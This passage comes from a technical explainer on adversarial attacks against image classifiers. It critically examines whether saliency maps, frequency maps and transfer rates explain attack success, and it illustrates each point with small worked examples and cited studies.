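A flat boundary does not by itself make a model robust, since model A's boundary is perfectly flat but lies only 0.4 from the image. Paiton and colleagues found differences between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but adversarial training changed distance and curvature together. Their data do not show whether curvature could predict which of two ordinarily trained networks is easier to attack, or whether it would improve the prediction once the boundary distance is known.

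## Do saliency maps explain why an attack succeeded?

Papers on adversarial attacks often report that a successful attack shifts a model's "attention" away from the object. "Attention" here usually refers to a saliency map, which scores how much each pixel matters to the model's output for one chosen class. In transformers, the word refers to self-attention weights, which set how much information each patch of the image takes from the others and aren't specific to any class.

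Zheng and colleagues call saliency maps "model attention". They conclude that successful attacks shift this attention from the important parts of an image to trivial ones, and that this shift leads to the misclassification. If they are right, saliency maps, unlike boundary distances, provide a reason for the error.

### From gradients to a picture

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient of one class's score, which shows the pixels where a tiny change would alter that score most. This map can miss pixels that matter. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2 the output is 1 but the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns no importance to the only input.

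Integrated gradients avoid this problem by comparing the image with a baseline, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the image and the baseline. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 1/2, so the input gets a score of 1/2 × 2 = 1. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

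These scores can be misleading too. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give scores of (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The second input seems more important at (1.5, 1.5), although the output is three times as sensitive to the first input at both points.

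Grad-CAM uses a late convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse grid of values covering the image. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the weighted channels, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result. The maps show broad regions with blurry outlines, whereas input gradients mostly highlight edges.

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that any map of pixel scores must leave out some information about the model. A linear model with D inputs has D weights and one bias, but a map has only D scores. Their method, FullGrad, therefore also scores the biases.

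It starts from an exact equation for ReLU networks. If such a network has no biases, doubling every pixel value doubles the output, and the same holds for any positive multiple. It follows that f(x) = ∇ₓf·x. A bias can be treated as one more input, which gives

f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b.

The function f(x) = 2·max(0, 3x − 1) + 0.5 outputs 4.5 at x = 1. The gradient with respect to x is 6, so the input contributes 6 × 1 = 6. The inner bias contributes 2 × (−1) = −2 and the outer bias contributes 0.5. These three contributions add up to the output of 4.5. In real networks, the biases include constants from normalisation layers. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these constants were often much larger than the ordinary biases.

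To turn the sum into a picture, FullGrad follows these steps:

1. Multiply each pixel value by its gradient.
2. For every channel in every convolutional layer, multiply the bias by the gradient at each position. This gives one grid per channel.
3. Take absolute values in each grid, rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.
4. Add everything together.

The equation is exact, but the picture only approximates it. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the −2 in the example would look like evidence for the class. Rescaling removes differences in scale between channels, so a channel whose largest contribution is 0.001 counts as much as one whose largest is 10. The picture also omits the biases of fully connected layers.

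Srinivas and Fleuret chose these steps because they produced the sharpest maps, but found that they worked badly for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, where the signs matter. An adversarial attack resembles that task because it also lowers the evidence for one class relative to another.

### The carousel, the squirrel and the dam

Zheng and colleagues drew FullGrad maps at intervals during attacks on a photograph of a carousel. When a transfer attack succeeded, the map gradually shifted off the carousel and the model's prediction changed to "four-poster bed", whereas the map stayed in place when an attack failed. They saw the same pattern in query attacks on a photograph of a squirrel, which the model came to classify as a beaver. In the failed attacks, the map stayed on or near the important regions.

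Both photographs were chosen because about 80% of the methods succeeded on them. If that figure refers to the 30 transfer attacks on the carousel photograph, about 24 succeeded and six failed. The failures probably came from weaker attacks, which may have changed the model's output less in every respect. A photograph that is unusually easy or hard to attack might also show a different pattern.

The account is puzzling for label-only attacks on the squirrel image. These attacks start from a misclassified image, so a map that begins on the squirrel and gradually leaves it is unexpected. A failed attack should also end with a misclassified image that is too distorted to count as a success, but Zheng and colleagues report that the model classified the images from failed attacks correctly throughout. The software may have trimmed the pictured images to fit the perturbation budget.

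A third photograph, of a dam, shows how the maps depend on that budget. At ε = 0.01, the transfer attack LGV changed the prediction to "groyne", a barrier built out from a shore, while DRA, IAA, FIA and NAA failed and the map stayed on the dam. At ε = 0.04, these four attacks moved the map to other features.

Zheng and colleagues think the four attacks need a larger perturbation budget because they create meaningful patterns instead of irregular noise. As the researchers raised the budget for IAA to as much as 0.12, the prediction changed from "dam" to "jellyfish" and then to "bubble", and bubble-like shapes appeared in the perturbation. This case supports their explanation better than the saliency maps do, because the shapes are plainly visible.

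The dam example also shows why an attack may succeed without shifting the region that the saliency map highlights. Dams and groynes are both barriers in water, so the same stretch of wall could support either label. A prediction can also be correct when the map misses the object. Fleuret's lecture course *Deep learning* describes a network whose score for "penguin" depended heavily on the ice and not on the penguin.

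### A new class can mean a new map

A saliency map can move simply because it explains a different class after the attack. Suppose a model with two inputs computes these scores:

squirrel = 3x₁ + x₂

beaver = x₁ + 4x₂

At (1, 0.6) the scores are 3.6 and 3.4, so the model predicts "squirrel". An attacker changes each input by 0.05, to (0.95, 0.65). The scores become 3.5 and 3.55, and the prediction changes to "beaver". Multiplying each input by its gradient gives these maps:

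| Class explained | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | (3, 0.6) | (2.85, 0.65) |
| Beaver | (1, 2.4) | (0.95, 2.6) |
| Predicted class | (3, 0.6) | (0.95, 2.6) |

The model is linear, so the gradients of both scores are the same as before, and the map for each class hardly changes. But the map for the predicted class moves from the first input to the second, because the predicted class has changed and the map now comes from the other row of the table. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the attack worked by making the model rely more on the second input.

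It therefore matters which class the maps in *BlackboxBench* explain. Zheng and colleagues give the FullGrad formula for a network with a single output, so a user has to choose one class's score. FullGrad's code takes the class as an input, according to its instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Grad-CAM software often chooses the class automatically. According to a comment in code from Idiap, the Swiss institute where Srinivas and Fleuret worked, the package pytorch-grad-cam explains the highest-scoring class if the user doesn't specify one.

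A change in the predicted class can't explain everything that Zheng and colleagues describe. Their sequences for successful transfer attacks end at the first iteration that fools the model, so the change could affect only the last map, where the prediction is "four-poster bed". The model still classifies all the earlier images as "carousel", so any shift in their saliency maps must have another cause.

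The effect may also be weaker in FullGrad than in Grad-CAM, because FullGrad adds maps from every convolutional layer, and Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *CAMERAS*, describe a network's earlier layers as insensitive to class. A simple test would be to draw the "carousel" and "four-poster bed" maps for the unaltered photograph. If they already differ as much as the maps from before and after the attack, the difference in class is enough to explain the apparent movement.

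### Attacks on the edge of the image

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (Alrasheedi and Zhong, 2023) tests a white-box attack that changes only the pixels along an image's border, widening the border one pixel at a time until the prediction changes. Across six convolutional networks and two vision transformers, the average success rate was 55.8% with a five-pixel border (about 8% of the image) and 95.2% with a 20-pixel border (about 32%).

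This design is useful for testing saliency maps because the attacked image differs from the original only at the border. Those changes must have caused the new prediction, so one can check whether a map highlights them.

Alrasheedi and Zhong drew Grad-CAM maps for three images. In a photograph of a church, an attack that changed a one-pixel border failed and left the map mostly on the building. Changing a five-pixel border succeeded and made the map completely different. With wider borders the map kept changing, although the true class and the wrong prediction both stayed the same. A switch of class therefore can't explain these later changes, and the same error can accompany several different maps.

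For a second photograph, failed attacks again changed the saliency map only slightly. This seems to support Zheng and colleagues, but the failed attacks also altered fewer pixels. A larger perturbation could change both the map and the prediction without the change in the map causing the change in the prediction.

The maps also did not reliably show where the attacker had changed the image. For two of the three images, border attacks made the maps highlight areas away from the border. Alrasheedi and Zhong also tried a visible patch and a visible frame. The maps highlighted both on the same two images but neither on the remaining one, even though both attacks fooled the model there.

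Alrasheedi and Zhong suggest that changing the border alters the contrast between parts of the image, which makes other areas important. That is possible, since a convolutional network combines information from distant pixels. A Grad-CAM map shows which areas of the image it is computed on support a class, and those need not be the areas the attacker changed. Three images are too few to show how often the two sets of areas differ.

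### Checks with random weights

A saliency map can outline an object neatly but contain little information about the model. An edge detector, for example, can outline a squirrel without using a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a model's trained weights with random ones and comparing the maps before and after. They randomised all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer while leaving the others trained. If the map hardly changes, it can't reveal much about what the model learned.

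A second check compares the trained model's saliency maps with those of a model trained on randomly shuffled labels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) explains that the shuffling breaks the link between images and classes. A map that looks the same for both models therefore can't show how the trained model uses that link.

Srinivas and Fleuret note that some saliency methods were insensitive to random weights. Integrated gradients was sensitive to them in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). On an Inception network, the rank correlation between the original and new maps fell close to zero once the last layer had random weights, and stayed there as the randomisation continued.

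*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found a problem with multiplying the gradient by the input, which is the first step in FullGrad. For a network fitted to randomised data, the map of a handwritten 3 still showed the 3. One likely reason is that the black background pixels in such an image have the value zero. Their product with any gradient is also zero, so even a meaningless gradient will trace the digit. FullGrad's other grids don't involve this multiplication, so the result doesn't show that the whole method fails.

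Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the full-gradient equation responds to every parameter that affects the output. Input gradients can miss some of these parameters. In the example with an output of 4.5, changing the outer bias from 0.5 to 100 leaves the input gradient at 6. But the proof applies to the separate contributions before FullGrad removes their signs and sizes to make a picture.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weight check depend on the test images. It used pictures containing more than one object and trained models to classify a particular one, so it was known which object should matter. Ordinary backpropagation, which gives the input gradient, and a modified version called guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object. Their maps also differed visibly from those of a random model. A method may therefore fail the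 original check partly because of the images used.

On its own, passing the check shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the maps of HiT, an interpretable transformer, had a low correlation with the maps produced after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, because a program that used the weights as the seed for a random pattern would also produce a different map for each set of weights, without explaining anything about the model's output.

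### Moving the map without changing the label

An attacker can also target the saliency map itself. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) and *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) showed that small changes to images can greatly alter their saliency maps without changing the predicted labels.

A small function shows how this can happen:

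f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|.

At (0.51, 0.50) the output is 2.03 and the gradient is (3, 1). At (0.50, 0.51) the output is still 2.03, but the gradient is (1, 3). Changing each input by 0.01 reverses their order of importance without affecting the output. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also reverse, from (1.53, 0.50) to (0.50, 1.53).

The map reverses because the function has a sharp fold where the two inputs are equal. Dombrowski and colleagues likewise trace the problem to the curvature of the network's output, and they propose smoothing the output to make the maps more stable. Smoothing the fold in the example would make the gradient change gradually, so the attacker would need a larger perturbation to reverse the map.

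These results show that changing the saliency map isn't enough to cause a misclassification. The change in the map during an ordinary attack could still be meaningful, because Ghorbani and Dombrowski searched specifically for perturbations that would change the map. An ordinary attack searches for a wrong label and may affect the map differently.

### Testing whether the shift matters

A better experiment would keep the explained class fixed. For the squirrel photograph, a researcher would draw both the "squirrel" map and the "beaver" map before and after the attack. Explaining the margin between the two classes would be even more informative.

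In the two-input squirrel model, the margin is 2x₁ − 3x₂. The contributions are (2, −1.8) before the attack and (1.9, −1.95) after it. Each changes only a little, but together they lower the margin from 0.2 to −0.05, which changes the prediction. The researcher needs the signs and sizes of the contributions to see this, so FullGrad's usual picture would not show it.

The next step would be to measure the shift over many images, for example by the share of total saliency that lies inside the object's outline. Failed attacks can serve as controls, but only if their perturbations are about as large as those of successful attacks. Otherwise the comparison has the same weakness as the one with narrow and wide borders. Random noise of the same size would be another control.

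Suppose the saliency map shifted away from the object in 90% of successful attacks and 85% of failed ones. Because the shift is almost as common in failed attacks, it would do little to explain success, even if a few striking pictures suggested otherwise. The researcher should also count successful attacks in which the map stays on the object, since these would show that an attack can succeed without the shift.

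A researcher can test whether the shift causes the error by changing the highlighted pixels and checking whether the prediction changes. Researchers often replace the pixels with black, but this creates artificial edges. Srinivas and Fleuret found that, for several saliency methods, removing the most salient pixels from ImageNet photographs changed a VGG-16 network's output about as much as removing random ones.

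They therefore removed the least salient pixels instead, reasoning that a good map should identify pixels that barely affect the model's output. Removing the pixels FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than removing those ranked lowest by Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and the other methods tested. They also removed the most salient pixels from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and retrained a network on the result. Accuracy fell most when FullGrad was used to choose the pixels. This supports FullGrad as a guide to useful pixels in ordinary images, though the retrained network may use cues that the original ignored, including the positions of the missing pixels.

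For adversarial images, the researcher can restore pixels to their original values instead of blacking them out. If restoring the highlighted 10% of pixels returns the label to "squirrel", the changes to those pixels were necessary for that attack. The mixed image can't exceed the perturbation budget, because each pixel has either its original value or its adversarial one.

This test also needs a control. In the two-input model, restoring only the first input gives (1, 0.65) and a margin of 0.05, while restoring only the second gives (0.95, 0.6) and a margin of 0.1. Either change returns the prediction to "squirrel". If the researcher restored only the input that the map highlights, that input would seem to be the cause, even though restoring the other would have worked just as well. The researcher should therefore also test restoring the same number of randomly chosen pixels, and the same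 number of the pixels that the map ranks lowest.

If restoring the highlighted pixels corrects the label much more often than either control does, those pixels include changes that the attack depends on. The test works on both vision transformers and convolutional networks, and needs only one query per restored image.

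## What do frequency maps reveal about a model's weak points?

Unlike a saliency map, which shows where in an image a model is sensitive, a frequency map shows the scale of the patterns it is sensitive to. Zheng and colleagues use frequency maps to explain why a perturbation made on one model fools only some other models.

### From pixels to waves

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across an image. A clear sky changes slowly from one side of a photograph to the other, so it consists mostly of low frequencies. Tweed alternates between light and dark every few pixels, which takes high frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) splits an image into waves. For an image x of H by W pixels, the coefficient of the wave with frequencies u and v is

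X(u, v) = Σ x(h, w) · e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W)), summed over all rows h and columns w.

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave, and its phase gives the position of the crests.

A row of four pixels from an even patch of sky, (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), has the coefficients (2.4, 0, 0, 0), with only the zero frequency present. A striped row, (0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3), has the coefficients (2.4, 0, 1.2, 0). The first coefficient is the same because both rows have the same average brightness, and the 1.2 represents the stripes.

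### What the frequency saliency map measures

The frequency saliency map (FSM) is the DFT of the model's input gradient. If g is the gradient and δ is a very small perturbation, the output changes by about g·δ, the sum over all pixels of gradient times change. Parseval's theorem allows the same sum to run over frequencies. With G and Δ for the transforms of g and δ, and N for the number of pixels,

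g·δ = (1/N) Σ |G(k)| · |Δ(k)| · cos φ(k), summed over all frequencies k,

where φ(k) is the difference in phase between the two waves. For a colour image, the three channels are added together. A large |G(k)| therefore means that a faint wave of frequency k can change the output a lot, provided its crests fall in the right places.

The two-pixel model A, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, has the gradient (3, 4). The DFT of two pixels is their sum and their difference, so the gradient's DFT is G = (7, −1). The model is therefore seven times as sensitive to a change in overall brightness as to a change in contrast between the pixels. At the image (1, 0.5), the margin is 2. Lowering both pixels by 2/7 is a perturbation with the DFT Δ = (−4/7, 0), and it changes the output by ½ × 7 × (−4/7) = −2, exactly enough to reach the boundary. If an attacker could only raise one pixel and lower the other by the same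 amount, each would have to change by 2, which is impossible with valid pixel values.

Like any gradient, the FSM describes the model's behavior only very close to one image, and its values depend on the scale of the logits. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) reduces a very similar map, based on the gradient of the loss, to one number that compares low frequencies with high ones.

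The map does not show which frequencies the model needs to classify an image correctly. Suppose a linear model has a sensitivity of 1 to a low frequency and 10 to a high one, and an image contains them at strengths of 100 and 1. Ignoring the factor 1/N, the low frequency contributes 100 to the output and the high one contributes 10. The FSM ranks the high frequency first, but removing the low one would change the output ten times as much. Real photographs also have most of their strength at low frequencies.

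Researchers remove frequencies from images to find out which ones a model relies on. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) removed 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum from training images, then tested the trained networks on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and 35% on ImageNet. High frequencies also carry usable information. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to high frequencies that people can barely see, and it reached 50% accuracy.

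### Testing a model with single waves

Yin and colleagues also introduced the Fourier heat map, which shows a model's error rate when waves of different frequencies are added to its input. The experimenter adds a single wave of fixed L2 norm to each test image, with a random sign in each colour channel, records how often the model is wrong, and repeats this for every frequency. The test needs only the model's predicted labels, not its gradients, so it works on a black box. But a 32 by 32 image has 514 distinct waves, so a full map averaged over 1,000 images takes 514,000 queries.

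The two maps can disagree because the FSM describes an infinitely small change with the best possible phase, while the heat map describes a large change whose phase isn't tuned to the image. For the heat map on ImageNet, Yin and colleagues used waves with an L2 norm of 15.7, more than five times the L2 budget of 3 in *BlackboxBench*.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) interprets a high error rate at a given frequency as vulnerability to attacks at that frequency. This is correct for attacks of the same size as the test perturbation, since an attacker who chooses the wave's sign could do at least as well as a random choice. But a low error rate does not show that the model is safe at that frequency, because an attacker can also choose the phase and combine many waves.

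Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the model much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. When they added noise only in a very narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

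### Six models in *BlackboxBench*

Zheng and colleagues drew FSMs for ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. The ordinary models were about equally sensitive to most frequencies but had little sensitivity to some, including the very lowest. The adversarially trained models had some sensitivity to every frequency, but most of their sensitivity was to the ones that had little effect on the ordinary models. These results broadly agree with the heat maps.

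They use these maps to explain why perturbations mostly transferred better between models with the same kind of training. They argue that adversarial perturbations are largely parallel to the gradient, so a perturbation's spectrum should match the FSM of the model it was made on. Models with the same kind of training have similar FSMs, so they should produce similar perturbations, which then transfer.

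The first step is roughly right for a single iteration of a sign-based attack. If the gradient's values follow a normal distribution, the gradient and its signs have a cosine similarity of about 0.8. But taking signs adds higher frequencies, because it turns a smooth wave into a square wave with sharp edges. Maiya and colleagues point out that this makes their own L∞ attacks leak from low frequencies into high ones.

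The inference from similar maps to similar perturbations is much weaker, because the maps show magnitude but not phase. Suppose one model's gradient on a row of four pixels is (1, 0, 0, 0) and another's is (0, 0, 1, 0). Both gradients have a magnitude of 1 at every frequency, so the models' FSMs are identical. But the first model responds only to the first pixel and the second only to the third, so an L2 attack along the first gradient would have no effect on the second model. Similarly, two networks could be sensitive to the same texture in opposite corners of a photograph and still have matching maps.

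The comparison includes each architecture with both kinds of training, so the resemblance within each group is unlikely to come from architecture alone. However, adversarial training also changes the distance to the decision boundary and the boundary's curvature, and any property that differs between the two groups would correlate with the transfer results just as well. Six models in two groups are too few to tell which of these properties matters. It is credible that training changes the sensitive frequencies, but the maps do not show that the models share features or that shared frequencies cause transfer.

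### Attacks restricted to a frequency band

A more direct test is to restrict perturbations to one band of frequencies and measure how often each band fools the model. The simplest version filters a finished perturbation, but this also makes the perturbation smaller, so a failure may be due to its size. Filtering the whole adversarial image is worse, because it also removes part of the photograph. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) describes how to avoid this loss by keeping one band of the adversarial image and taking the rest of the spectrum from the original.

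The strongest version applies the restriction during the attack, so that the attack can find the best perturbation within the band. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) did this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the DFT that uses only cosines. They kept the same number of components whether these were low-frequency, middle-frequency, high-frequency or randomly chosen. Without this control, a low-frequency attack might do well just because it has fewer possibilities to search.

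On 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs with a budget of 16/255, the low-frequency attack beat the other three restricted attacks. It was worse than an unrestricted attack against an ordinary model, but it succeeded faster against an adversarially trained model and transferred better to defended models. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low frequencies as undefended ones. The improved transfer is better evidence for Zheng and colleagues' explanation than the FSMs are, because Sharma and colleagues directly changed the perturbation's frequencies.

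They also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255, keeping only the lowest frequencies:

| Components kept | Share of all components | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 54.6% |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 48.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% |

Restricting the attack only weakened it. But the model misclassifies 12.9% of unaltered images, and the success rates seem to include these. If so, the full attack added 41.7 percentage points of errors and the most restricted one added 13.6. The lowest 1.6% of components would then be enough to produce about a third of the effect.

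Maiya and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack to test ResNet-18 models with attacks restricted to frequency bands across the whole spectrum. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful against the ordinary model, and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the models were most sensitive at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training, which made them more robust across the spectrum.

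This last result seems to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training on ImageNet gives little protection at low frequencies. The training may explain the difference, because Sharma and colleagues' defended model learned from adversarial examples made on other models, while Maiya and colleagues generated them against the model being trained. The budgets also differed by a factor of four, and Sharma and colleagues' defended and undefended models had different architectures.

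### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency noise?

The belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency has both a theoretical and an empirical basis. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) argues that, for the same spectral energy, changing low frequencies tends to distort the image more, so an attacker who wants a small perturbation should prefer high ones. This does not follow for the norms that attackers usually use. On four pixels, the perturbations (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) are the lowest and highest frequencies, yet both have an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.2. People may notice one more easily than the other, but these norms do not measure visibility. Sharma and colleagues found their low-frequency perturbations visible at 16/255.

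The evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency depends partly on what they are compared with. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations made on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model were spread evenly over the spectrum. Such perturbations look like high-frequency noise next to a photograph, which is mostly low-frequency. An even spread also puts three quarters of the energy outside the square that covers the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, because three quarters of the frequencies lie there. On the adversarially trained model, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, much like the photographs.

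Some results do suggest that high frequencies are a weak point. *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that high-frequency attacks succeeded with smaller perturbations than low-frequency ones. But it limited the strength of each frequency separately, so a band with more frequencies would allow a larger total perturbation. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still motivates a new attack by citing work that blames a model's vulnerability to slight distortions on its reliance on high-frequency features.

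Newer experiments give little support to a general rule. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted PGD to frequency bands when attacking vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. With a budget of 8/255, the high-frequency attack succeeded on about 82% of 400 samples, and the low-frequency attack was also highly effective. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the spectra of PGD perturbations and found less reliance on high frequencies in an ordinary ImageNet transformer than in its CIFAR-10 counterpart. This fits Maiya and colleagues' view that the pattern depends on the dataset, although the comparison did not test attacks restricted to frequency bands.

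A perturbation's spectrum depends on the attack as well as the target model. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) creates perturbations through a generative model's decoder, which turns compact codes into images. On 100 images, its perturbations were concentrated near zero frequency, while those of attacks that alter pixels directly extended to higher frequencies.

Defences that blur or compress images to remove high frequencies may stop a perturbation made without knowledge of the filter, but an attacker who knows about the filter can search for another perturbation among the remaining frequencies. Yin and colleagues expected this search to succeed easily, because their ordinary model was vulnerable at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest. Athalye and colleagues' successful attack on the JPEG defence is consistent with this, although it was not restricted to low frequencies.

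## What does a transfer rate between two models measure?

The transfer rate is the success rate on a target model of perturbations made on a surrogate.

Researchers usually test many pairs of models and arrange the rates in a transfer matrix. If the rows are surrogates and the columns are targets, the entry in row i and column j is the success rate on model j of perturbations made on model i. The diagonal entries are white-box success rates, because the surrogate and the target are the same model. The average of a row indicates how useful that model is as a surrogate, and the average of a column indicates how easily perturbations from the other models fool that model. Both averages depend on which other models are in the matrix.

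A transfer rate also depends on details of the attack. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon made targeted perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on Xception, another convolutional network. With the same models, photographs and budget, the transfer rate was 10.4% when the attack used the standard cross-entropy loss and 45.9% when it maximised the logit of the target class.

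### What counts as a success

The usual untargeted transfer rate counts any mistake the target makes on the adversarial images, whether or not the surrogate made the same one. If an untargeted attack makes the surrogate classify a squirrel as a beaver, the attack counts as transferring whether the target predicts "beaver" or "teapot". *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) counted the two cases separately and found that transferred perturbations tend to cause the same mistake, but that different mistakes occur even between similar models.

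Two models can also make the same mistake by coincidence. If squirrels are easily mistaken for beavers, each model might predict "beaver" in 60% of its errors on squirrel images, whatever the perturbation. Both models would then predict "beaver" in 36% of the cases where both are wrong, even if they had nothing else in common.

Targeted attacks mostly avoid this problem if the researcher picks the target class at random, as Springer and colleagues did for each of 1,000 photographs. They argue that when a targeted attack transfers, the two networks probably rely on similar information and use it in the same way. Targeted transfer is better evidence for this than untargeted transfer. However, a perturbation of 16/255 is large enough that it might contain recognisable features of the target class, and a good classifier could respond to those without sharing any of the surrogate's flaws.

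### Which images count

As with query attacks, researchers differ on which images to include. Zheng and colleagues define a transfer as any change in the target's prediction, even if the change corrects a mistake. Springer and colleagues include photographs that the target already misclassifies, but they also plot the success rate on unperturbed photographs for comparison. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports the target's accuracy on the perturbed images, which is low when transfer is high. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) counts only the images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

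A transfer rate depends on whether it includes perturbations that fail to fool the surrogate. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 images and fools the surrogate on 60. The target misclassifies 30 of those 60 and 5 of the other 40. The transfer rate is 35% over all the images and 50% over those that fooled the surrogate. An attacker can get the higher rate without querying the target, by testing each image on the surrogate and discarding the failures.

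The transfer rate also depends on which photographs are attacked. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, found that transfer success could differ by up to 12.5% between random samples of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. That is the gap between the most extreme of many samples, which is much wider than the gap between two typical ones, so it need not conflict with the stable averages that Zheng and colleagues found across five such samples.

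A transfer rate also describes a whole set of images and may be a poor guide to any one of them. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) argues that an attacker has practically no way to predict whether a particular adversarial image will fool a particular unseen model. This matters most to an attacker who must succeed on the first try.

### The size of the perturbation

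Two very similar models can have a transfer rate of zero if the perturbations are only just large enough to fool the surrogate. Take the two-pixel model A, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, and add a model B:

f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 3.5.

At the image (1, 0.5), both models have a margin of 2 and an L2 boundary distance of 0.4. Their gradients, (3, 4) and (4, 3), have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, so they are about 16 degrees apart.

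An attacker who uses A as the surrogate moves the image in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). Each unit of distance lowers A's margin by 5 and B's margin by 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. The image crosses A's boundary at a distance of 0.4 and B's boundary at 2/4.8 = 0.417. A perturbation of length 0.4 leaves B with a margin of 0.08, so the attack fails on B. With both models unchanged, a perturbation an eighth longer, at 0.45, lowers B's margin to −0.16, so the attack succeeds.

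Transfer also depends on the choice of norm. Under an L∞ budget, the best attack on either model lowers both pixels by the same amount, and the image reaches both models' boundaries when that amount is 2/7, so even the smallest successful L∞ attack on A transfers to B.

Transfer can also succeed in one direction and fail in the other. Let model C be f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, which has the same gradient as A but a margin of 3, so its boundary is 0.6 away. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker computes the same perturbation from either model, and it fools A but not C. Transfer therefore succeeds from C to A and fails from A to C, although the gradients are identical.

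In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) found a similar dependence on size in models that estimate the direction of motion in a video. The models are a group of 50 networks called flyvis, whose connections follow the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system, and a group of ordinary convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on the same task. An attack succeeds if the estimated direction is more than 90 degrees from the true one.

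When Dhawan used the smallest perturbation that worked on each surrogate, 15% of attacks transferred between flyvis models and 29% between CNNs of the same size. With the same fixed budget for all surrogates, flyvis models had the higher rate, at 61% compared with 50% for CNNs. The fixed budget was about 1.4 times the median smallest perturbation for flyvis, which was apparently enough to move many attacks past other models' decision boundaries.

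It is unclear which group has the higher transfer rate. Each CNN rate comes from only 24 outcomes, with 7 successes at the smallest size and 12 at the fixed budget. Even if those outcomes were independent, each rate would have a standard error of nine or ten percentage points. The increase within flyvis is much more reliable, because 50 models form 2,450 ordered pairs.

Dhawan's fixed-budget results were also asymmetric, with transfer succeeding in 45% of cases from flyvis to CNNs and 25% from CNNs to flyvis. Flyvis models generally needed larger perturbations than the smallest CNNs, so they may resemble model C, whose boundary is farther away. This can't be the whole explanation, because with the smallest perturbations, attacks made on flyvis models were still larger than those made on the smallest CNNs. That should have made the asymmetry greater, yet both transfer rates were about 11%.

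### Does a shared architecture predict transfer?

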